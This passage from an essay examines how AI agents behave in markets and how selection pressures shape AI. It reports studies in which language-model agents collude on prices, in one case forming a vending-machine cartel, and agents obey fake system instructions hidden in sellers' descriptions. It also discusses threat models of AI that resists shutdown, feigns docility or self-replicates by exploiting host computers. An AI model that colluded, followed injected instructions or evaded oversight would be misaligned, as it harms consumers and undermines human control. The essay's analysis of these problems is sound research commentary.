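In each of these markets, someone outside the market set the goal and supplied a way to check the result. Money was a way of keeping score. No person lost money when an agent in Economy of Minds went bankrupt, and the researchers switched off the payments after training. These experiments test the market as a method for solving a given task, and they show that it can evidently work.

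A market between people, by contrast, has to reconcile what they want. A used bicycle has no correct price, and each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Whether the sale was good depends on what the buyer and seller wanted and whether their agents pursued it, which a high score on mathematics problems does little to show.

### Agents that shop and haggle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real owners and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got $100 to spend, and the agents traded for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and 46 percent of the participants who were asked said they would pay for such a service. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, which left gaps in what the agents knew, and one agent bought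 its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

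If the same person ends up with the bike either way, both prices are efficient in the welfare theorem's sense, and the stronger agent only shifts money from one user to the other. But people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each, so the weaker agents may have missed trades that would have helped both sides.

The participants hardly noticed when Haiku got them worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Competition between providers of agents can't do much to help customers who don't know they are getting worse deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so an owner probably couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

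In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargain over cars, electronics and houses. Weaker agents again cost their owners money. Some buying agents went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and some selling agents accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buying agents with larger budgets also settled sooner and got smaller discounts, even though they were still told to get the lowest price. A buyer could therefore lose money by telling her agent how much she could afford.

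In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger simulated market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one version, a customer's agent had to find a restaurant that offered certain dishes and amenities, such as live music, at the lowest price. A meal that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer.

When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves, but most of the leading models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and knows nothing about its amenities. So talking to the restaurants' agents evidently gave them useful information.

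When the number of restaurants in the search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer list should not have hurt them, because a shopper can always ignore the extra restaurants. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however long the list was.

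The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model, they chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time, and they almost never chose the third. A restaurant in this market gains more by replying quickly than by charging less or cooking better. The market's rules matter a great deal here, as they did with Gode and Sunder's random traders. A platform that held all offers for a minute and then delivered them together might remove much of the advantage of speed, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test this.

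Some businesses in the experiment invented awards and reviews, or hid fake system instructions in their descriptions telling agents to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the fake instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones may well make fewer mistakes.

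### Prices above the competitive level

Better agents may also push prices up, because a selling agent that serves its owner well will look for ways to charge more. Competition is supposed to keep prices down. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether it does when language models set the prices.

In the simulated market, AI agents set prices for two sellers that each pay $1 per unit. The competitive price is $1.47, at which neither seller could earn more that period by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92. The agents could see past prices and their own sales, and were told to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. GPT-4, tested around the start of 2024, charged well above the competitive price and sometimes above the monopoly price. In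 a later test with GPT-5.2, the median price was $1.72, a little over halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The demand formula in the experiment shows why undercutting is unattractive. When both sellers charge $1.92, each earns $33.75 per period. If one of them cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, it earns about $41, a gain of about $7. But if the rival retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, each earns $22.29. One period at that price costs the first seller more than $11, which is more than it gained. An agent that looks a few periods ahead and expects retaliation will keep its price high.

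The agents' notes suggest that they reasoned this way. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices for several periods.

High prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ or there are more of them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar market with versions of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1:

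| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results give some support to the market argument, because the overcharge almost disappeared with five sellers. But it grew when the number of sellers rose from two to three, and many markets for particular goods have only two or three serious sellers. Using models of different sizes didn't help either, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

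Small technical choices can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. With most conventional pricing algorithms, it did. Language models that read the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high. When they worked from a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for many periods at a time, competition between them drove prices down towards cost. A regulator who knew which model a shop used and had read its instructions might still be unable to predict whether prices would stay high.

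When agents can talk to each other, some collude openly. The testing company Andon Labs has AI models run competing vending machines in a simulation. In a test reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. A later test put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same simulated street and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when each bottle cost them $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, not Sol, finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Cartels often break up like this, but even after Sol's one-cent cut, its customers were still paying 64 cents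 more than the bottle cost.

The pricing experiments mostly used a formula in place of buyers. Real buyers could have agents that compare every shop in seconds, which would make it more profitable to undercut a rival. This may help keep prices down, but probably not enough by itself. In the market that Bichler and colleagues studied, every buyer already went to the cheapest seller, and some pairs of sellers' agents still kept prices high. Those agents did what their owners wanted, so making agents loyal to their users doesn't protect the people on the other side of the deal.

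### Sharing a limited resource

Agents can also harm their own users by competing for something they all need. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve. Each agent represented a household that made electricity by day and needed it at night, and was instructed to keep its own supply running. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others took. They could draw less from the reserve by cutting some of their own demand.

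Like a fish population, the reserve grows fastest at half its maximum size. Suppose it can hold 100 units and grows by 10 units a day when it holds 50. At 25 units it would grow by only 7.5 a day, and at 10 units by 3.6. So taking too much now leaves less for everyone later, including whoever took it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, using four copies of one model each time. All three models preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed the fastest refill rate, and all three overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate. At 20 percent, the average reserve fell below the halfway point within five to seven rounds, and the agents later had to rely more on backup power.

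Restraint would have benefited each user here, although people usually explain this kind of failure by saying that it doesn't. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely selfish users would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before. The agents' behaviour looked more like that of users who care much less about the future. Their instructions were to keep the power on, and they gave too much weight to keeping it on in the current round.

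In larger groups, restraint may actually leave a user worse off. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose agents played three games about shared interests in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In one game, each player can put $1 into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among the group. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with $2. But a player gets back only 50 cents of her own dollar in a group of four, and only about 3 cents in a group of 64.

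The users chose between three small models and between selfish and public-spirited instructions, and they tended to copy others who had earned more. Willis and colleagues then measured how much of the possible benefit the groups achieved, with 0 percent for the worst possible total and 100 percent for the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
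| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, 81 to 91 percent of users ended up with selfish instructions. More capable models won't necessarily do better, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in games like the common fund.

Something similar has already happened outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues cite the web crawlers that AI companies use to collect training data. These crawlers requested so many pages at once that they knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. Each crawler was working as intended, and the sites had no way to charge for the load.

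Both experiments left out the arrangements that people use to protect shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that have preserved theirs by monitoring use and increasing the penalties for repeated offences. The agents couldn't identify or punish offenders, and they couldn't negotiate limits, which agents might be able to do more easily than people. The results therefore apply to agents that strangers release into a shared system that has no rules.

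## What selection favours

In Willis and colleagues' simulated games, users copied whoever had earned more, and in the larger groups selfish instructions spread until most users had them. The case for decentralised use relies on the same process to produce good outcomes. Many people try different things, drop what fails and copy what works, so good ways of using AI should spread even if nobody could have picked them out in advance.

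### Success without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian worked out the classic version of this idea for firms. He argued that economists needn't assume that business owners know how to maximise profits, because only firms that make a profit survive, whatever their owners were thinking. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road, and they look like good planners even though they were lucky. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed route.

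This lets an economist predict how an industry will respond to a change without assuming that anyone in it is clever. Suppose wages rise and no owner adjusts his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm therefore uses fewer workers per machine, as if the owners had worked out how to respond to the higher wages. Alchian also allowed for owners who copy successful firms, including some who copy badly and find something better by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

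Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* similarly argues that in decentralised AI, users, developers and resources move from approaches that fail to those that work. A centralised project runs fewer experiments, judges them by what its leaders can see and value, and loses what it has learned if it fails. More experiments do make success more likely. If each new way of using AI in a clinic has a 1 percent chance of being a major improvement, a health ministry that tries ten of them has about a 10 percent chance of finding one. A thousand clinics, each trying a different way, would almost certainly find one. But if the clinics all ask the same model for ideas, they may not try different ones.

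Alchian was cautious about how far selection goes. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors, which it can do "even if all the competitors loaf". Luck can also look like skill. He cited a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel about two million Parisians who pair off to toss coins, each pair stopping when the players are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each of them one player would have led since the first toss.

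He also doubted that trial and error leads a firm to the best method. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down to reach a higher one. If conditions keep changing, nobody can tell whether this year's method is better than last year's. Users of AI seem to be in this position, since the models they are learning to use change every few months.

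The Cosmos argument also depends on the premise that what spreads is what serves people. Alchian needed to assume only that profitable firms survive. Profit usually requires pleasing customers, but customers can be pleased with things that are bad for them or for others. El and Zou's experiment suggests that models competing for approval can become less truthful. The Cosmos essay describes a related risk, that AI could become an "autocomplete for life" which suggests people's next action, job or relationship until they lose the ability to choose for themselves. Such a product might keep its users because they no longer compared it with anything else. Bad products would then stop losing users, and the essay's argument relies on that loss to remove errors.

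### Machines that build machines

The premise can also fail when buyers know exactly what they want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines use electricity to produce consumption goods for people and new machines. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each machine lasts one round of production, so some of the output has to replace the machines.

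Each machine's software determines how its output is split. The parameter h is the number of new machines a machine makes before it makes anything for people. A machine that can produce f units in total makes h or f new machines, whichever is smaller, and turns the rest into consumption goods. Every new machine carries a copy of the software of the machine that made it. Owners can only choose how much electricity to give a machine or unplug it.

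Suppose, with invented numbers, that total output depends on how many machines share the electricity:

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Each then produces two units, one machine to replace itself and one consumption good, so the efficient software has an h of 1. With 300 machines, each gets so little electricity that it produces only one unit, which goes into replacing it.

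The market equilibrium is of the same kind as the one in the first welfare theorem. Profits are zero, because otherwise firms would enter or leave. The market for machines balances only if each machine leaves exactly one successor.

Ely and Szentes then ask what happens if a copying error changes the software in a few machines, too few to affect prices. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no such variant can multiply faster than the ordinary machines. Biologists use the same test to determine whether a mutant can invade a population.

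### Buyers who can read the software

Suppose a consumption good, an efficient machine, and the electricity the machine uses each cost $1. The owner spends $2 on the machine and its electricity, sells one new machine and one consumption good for a total of $2, and breaks even.

Suppose a copying error produces a machine with an h of 1.5. Buyers who can read its software may refuse to pay anything for it or its copies. Even an owner who gets the machine for free and buys $1 of electricity ends up with one and a half worthless machines and half a consumption good, so he loses 50 cents. Using less electricity doesn't make the machine profitable, so he leaves it unplugged and the variant dies out. Ely and Szentes prove in Theorem 1 that prices can protect the efficient outcome in this way from every possible variant. So when software is transparent, the economy behaves much as one would expect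 from the first welfare theorem.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the market will arrive at these prices. If buyers paid $1 for every machine regardless of its software, the outcome would also be efficient at first. But the variant would earn its owner $1.50 from machines and 50 cents from a consumption good, the same $2 as an ordinary machine. The owner would have no reason to unplug it, and it would become one and a half times as common each round. So buyers have to read the software and pay less for machines that copy themselves too much.

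If nobody can read the software, all machines sell for the same price and such variants spread. Ely and Szentes find only one other kind of equilibrium, a stable one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Each of the 300 machines in the example has just enough electricity to produce one unit, so a variant with a higher h still makes only one copy. A variant that sets something aside for people makes less than one copy, so it disappears.

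### Buyers who can almost read it

The main result concerns the case in between, where buyers get a reading of how many copies a machine has made, off by a random error of at most a in either direction. An efficient machine makes one copy, so its readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a, and buyers pay the full price for any reading in that range. Buyers can identify a variant with an h above 1 only when its reading exceeds 1 + a.

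To be as unfavourable as possible to the variant, Ely and Szentes assume that all its copies are lost whenever that happens. As long as it has enough electricity to make h copies, the number that survive, on average, is then:

h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. Equation 9 gives the rate at which this number changes as h increases:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

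The function g is the density of the error, which measures how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the benefit of making more copies, and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. As h gets close to 1, the benefit approaches 1 while the loss approaches zero, because the largest errors are vanishingly rare. A small enough increase in copying therefore always brings a net benefit.

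For example, suppose that the error is at most 0.1 and that its density falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at either end:

| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

Between the last two rows, the extra copying falls to a tenth, but the chance of detection falls to a hundredth. Market selection acts strongly against large deviations but barely at all against small ones.

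Small advantages compound. If a variant copies itself 1 percent faster than its rival each round, its numbers relative to its rival's grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 rounds (1.01^1000). If it starts as one machine in a million, it makes up about 2 percent of all machines by then, and more than half after another 400 rounds.

According to Theorem 3, when readings are imperfect in this way, the only stable equilibrium is the one with no human consumption. The proof shows where the economy can settle, but not how it gets there. Presumably, machines that make 1 percent too many copies would in turn lose ground to machines that make 2 percent too many, and so on.

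### What the result depends on

Ely and Szentes write that even the slightest imperfection is enough, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely and larger ones never happened, a variant making 1 percent extra copies would be detected 5 percent of the time. Its numbers would shrink by about 4 percent a round, and the efficient outcome could survive. Real measurement errors more often tail off gradually, as the theorem requires, so this limits the claim but doesn't refute it.

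The buyers' pricing rule seems less realistic. They pay full price for any reading that an efficient machine could give. Taken literally, if errors of any size are possible, however rare, buyers pay full price for a machine whose reading suggests it made five copies. Trusting every plausible reading makes sense while variants are very rare. Once variants are common, a stage the theorem doesn't cover, a sensible buyer would pay less for a suspiciously high reading, which might stop the invasion partway.

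The result also assumes unlimited time. In the example, the variant with 1 percent extra copies gains about 0.5 percent a round, so it needs about 2,800 rounds to become a million times more common relative to its rivals. If the readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-growing variant could need about 276,000 rounds. That would take about six months for software that copies itself every minute, but far longer if each round means building a factory.

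Prices are the only defence in the model, which has no inspectors, courts or laws. Suppose that inspectors could read the software of a random 1 percent of machines each round and scrap any variants they found. This would more than cancel the variant's 0.5 percent advantage, so people would need to understand only a few machines, though they would have to understand those perfectly. Nobody can yet understand a large AI model that well. Inspectors who relied on behavioural tests would have the same trouble with small deviations as the buyers do. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the system around it, with measurable thresholds for when regulators should step in.

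The assumption furthest from current practice is that machines build their own successors and pass on their software unchanged. People in the model can't modify the software, whereas AI providers constantly retrain their AI models and decide which ones to release. Ely and Szentes mention robots that build robots and AI that helps to train AI, the second of which is closer to what already happens. An AI model that helped to write its successor's training data might pass on a slight bias in favour of its own kind, but the developers would have many chances to remove it, on purpose or by accident. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that today's AI market will starve anyone, but it does show that competitive prices can fail to correct an error that helps a product to spread, even when buyers have very good information.

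### Wild animals or farm animals

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader argument that doesn't require machines to build machines. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since they differ from each other, developers base new ones on old ones, and some are copied or imitated more widely than others.

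Hendrycks expected the result to be selfish AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that help it spread but harm others, whether or not it intends to. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so a firm using the first may beat its rivals. An agent that is hard to switch off tends to stay in use. Competition also pushes firms to hand more decisions to AI and check fewer of them. Animals sometimes help their relatives, or others that can return the favour, but Hendrycks thought people would have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves.

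In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too, and that what selection favours depends on who controls reproduction. Wild animals compete to survive, which favours selfishness, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. AI is domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to develop, release and discard.

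Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition can make a dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They credit regulation and better engineering, as well as customers' preferences, for safer flying. The comparison with AI also depends on whether customers recognise harm, since plane crashes are widely reported, while many ChatGPT users liked its flattery.

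Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI to kill. They accept that an AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile, but they object that it would have no reason to pretend unless it were already selfish. Their objection answers the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. It is less reassuring if a model picks up something like selfishness in another way, a possibility they leave aside because it wouldn't be an evolutionary explanation.

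In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human direction. They think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeding made animals easier to control, but people select AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can use a computer network.

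Their exchange about open-weight models is the most relevant to decentralised use. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, quotes Müller and colleagues' objection that the domestication argument assumes central control. They say that when anyone can copy and modify a model, many people decide what spreads, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that animals and crops never had a central breeding programme either. Thousands of farmers made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and dogs developed in many different directions as a result. He argues that many breeders make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

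Boudry seems to be right that having many breeders differs from having none. But Müller and colleagues point out that platforms may choose AI that holds people's attention or gets past filters, and attackers may choose AI that is good at attacking. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, but he insists that the harm comes from human aims and not from blind evolution. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, similarly rejects biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers are responsible for their work in a way that nobody is for true evolution.

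That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't show that what spreads is what serves people. Cigarettes spread widely through people's choices in a market. The domestication reply is a good answer to Hendrycks' prediction that competition by itself will make AI selfish, but it does little to defend the market argument, which holds only if breeders want things that are good for everyone else.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, so they may overlook rare but catastrophic failures. A model that fails disastrously once in a million uses has about a 90 percent chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is a risk but notes that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Ely and Szentes' economy partly fits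 both views. Owners can unplug their machines, as a breeder can stop an animal from breeding, but a variant still spreads if its extra copying is too slight for anyone to notice.

These critics all agree that AI that copied itself without human supervision would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They warn that imperfect controls would favour whatever escapes them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Such control is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and copy a model. Boudry supports a narrower ban on releasing self-replicating agents. This would leave most uses of open-weight models alone, but it would be hard to enforce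 against someone who modifies a downloaded model in private.

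## Costs that fall on other people

AI users can harm each other even if every one of them understands the product, has an honest provider and runs an agent that does exactly what she asks. Similarly, a breeder may choose a guard dog that suits him perfectly but whose barking keeps the whole street awake.

Suppose 1,000 people can each gain $10 from some use of AI, and each person's use costs every other person two cents. Each person is $10 better off using it whatever the others do, so they all use it. Each then gains $10 but loses $19.98, two cents for each of the 999 other users, and ends up $9.98 worse off than if nobody had used it.

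Better information wouldn't help, because a user can know all these numbers and still have no reason to stop. If she gave up her $10, the other 999 users would still cost her $19.98. Competition wouldn't help either, since a provider that banned the use would lose customers to one that allowed it.

The result depends on how many people there are. In a group of 100, each person would lose only $1.98 to the others and come out $8.02 ahead. In a group of more than 501, each person would lose more than they gain, so a habit that does no net harm among early adopters can become harmful as it spreads, even though nobody behaves any differently. The result also depends on the two cents that each use costs every other person. If people could halve that cost, all 1,000 would just about break even.

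### Applications and papers that nobody has time to read

Job applications come fairly close to this pattern. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from the recruiting firm Ashby of about 291 applications per hire, compared with about 100 in early 2021. If each application takes five minutes to read, that is about 24 hours per hire instead of eight. *AI sludge has entered the job search* (The Star, 2025) describes a consultant in Utah who received more than 1,200 applications within a few days and took down the advertisement. Three months later she was still narrowing down the candidates.

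Estimates of the increase in applications vary widely and use different measures. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) compares current numbers with those before the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports a 412 percent rise in applications per recruiter, a figure from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Applications per hire also rise when companies hire fewer people, and applications per recruiter rise when they employ fewer recruiters, so AI probably accounts for only part of the larger figures.

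Other people also lose more than reading time. Employers used to learn something from a letter written for a particular job, because it took effort to write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com, a site where companies hire freelancers, gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. According to Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the study found that using AI raised a worker's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51 percent. But the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether it led to a callback fell by 52 percent. Employers turned to work histories instead, which presumably made things harder for newcomers.

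Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data on programming jobs from the same site to estimate how this loss of information could affect a whole market. Before language models, a letter one standard deviation better tailored helped a programmer as much as lowering his bid by $26. When they simulated a market in which letters reveal nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

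Employers gained slightly in the simulation because wages fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group lost 4 percent of their gains from the market, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1 percent. That loss is small, but it falls heavily on the most capable workers. By design, the simulation excludes other effects of AI, such as making programmers more productive.

Recruiters have responded with AI filters, which are one way to reduce the two cents. Walker cites a survey in which about 49 percent of hiring managers said AI had improved the quality of candidates. But only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. A filter that rejects good applicants may save recruiters time, but it harms those applicants.

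Science has a similar problem. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time, so other authors may wait days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). Researchers also use AI for legitimate work such as analysing data, and some of the extra papers are presumably worth reading.

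### Useful reports that overwhelm their readers

The free program curl transfers data over the internet, and most phones, cars and games consoles contain a copy. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. Until early 2026 the project paid people who found security flaws in curl. AI made it easy to send in reports of invented flaws, and the maintainers spent so much time on these that they stopped paying for reports altogether.

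Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the invented flaws had almost disappeared by April. Reports were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all the senders had used AI. But 15 to 16 percent of the reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, and more of the others described an ordinary bug. Ending the payments may have driven away the people who were guessing, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

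At that rate, the maintainers read six or seven reports for each vulnerability they confirm. If each report takes four hours to check, which is only a guess, confirming one vulnerability takes them about 26 hours. If fixing it is worth a hundredth of a cent per installation, the fix is worth $3 million in total. The benefit to strangers could be worth far more than the maintainers' time, but the maintainers do nearly all of the work.

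That cost is still considerable. In May, Stenberg wrote that the project was getting more than one report a day, that he was working more than ever before, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg (2026) called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The break protected the maintainers, but any flaw that nobody could report in July stayed open longer, including to attackers with the same tools. The version of curl announced for 14 October had fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity.

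Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He concluded that they weren't worried. They may also have reasoned that curl's fixes are free to everyone, so each could let the others pay.

### Bargaining over the harm

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people affected by an externality could solve it themselves if bargaining were easy. Suppose an AI company would earn $30 by crawling a small website, and the extra traffic would cost the site's owner $50. If the owner has the right to refuse, the company can't offer him enough to change his mind. If the company has the right to crawl, the owner will pay it between $30 and $50 to stay away. The site isn't crawled in either case, which is the efficient result. If the crawl were worth $80 to the company, it would go ahead in either case. Who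 holds the right affects who pays whom, but not whether the site is crawled.

Coase assumed that bargaining costs nothing in order to see what would follow, but he stressed that real bargaining is often too expensive. It would hardly be worth writing an email over a loss of two cents. AI agents could change this, because they can negotiate without taking up anybody's time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that agents could dramatically reduce the cost of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. They build on Coase's 1937 essay about why firms exist, but if expensive bargaining also keeps people from settling externalities, cheap agents should lead to more settlements.

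Shahidi and colleagues name externalities between agents as one reason why markets full of agents may be inefficient. Their example is job applications that overwhelm employers. In a September 2025 draft, they wrote that applications that are easy to send had already "led to excessive congestion in the labor market", but in the later version they say only that such applications may flood employers.

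Shahidi and colleagues expect companies to hide their prices in more elaborate ways once AI agents get good at comparing them. Where products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because each buyer finds the product that suits her best and is less willing to switch. They consider the overall effect on welfare an open empirical question.

Easy bargaining can cause congestion too. An agent can carry on many negotiations at once and start them very early. The chapter gives the example of negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. This is convenient for the tenant, but a landlord may face hundreds of agents whose owners will each rent at most one home, and he would need his own agent to answer them.

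Even when bargaining is free, someone must first settle who owns what. Website owners complain that AI agents take their data without sharing the cost of producing it, while agent providers complain that websites block them to limit competition. Shahidi and colleagues think courts and regulators will have to resolve this dispute. In the meantime, Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced pay-per-crawl, a feature that lets owners charge crawlers for access. This gives owners something close to a property right, but only against crawlers they can recognise, and a capable agent can imitate a person browsing.

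Bargaining also requires people to know whom they are dealing with. LWN, a free software news site, recounts how Stenberg tried to keep AI-written reports out of curl. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but a banned person could open a new account the next day. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that verify that each account belongs to a different human, including one that scans irises. These could make bans effective, but only if very many people joined.

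Then somebody has to enforce the agreement. Otherwise an agreement to send fewer job applications could break down as quickly as the cartel in the vending-machine simulation did.

Suppose the 1,000 users have clear rights, verified identities and a court that enforces their contracts. If 999 of them agree to stop, the last one does best by refusing to sign and keeping her $10. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove this temptation, and agents could collect the signatures in seconds. But any user could then claim that she gains $30 from the use and demand compensation, and nobody could check her claim. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem arises even with one buyer and one seller. If neither knows what the good is worth to the other, and it might be worth more to either of them, no voluntary procedure can guarantee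 every worthwhile trade without a subsidy from outside. Their proof assumes that communication takes no time or effort, so faster agents can't solve the problem.

### Charges and limits

An older remedy, proposed by the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is to tax an activity by the amount of damage it does to others. For the 1,000 users, this would be a tax of $19.98 per use, so anyone who gains only $10 would stop.

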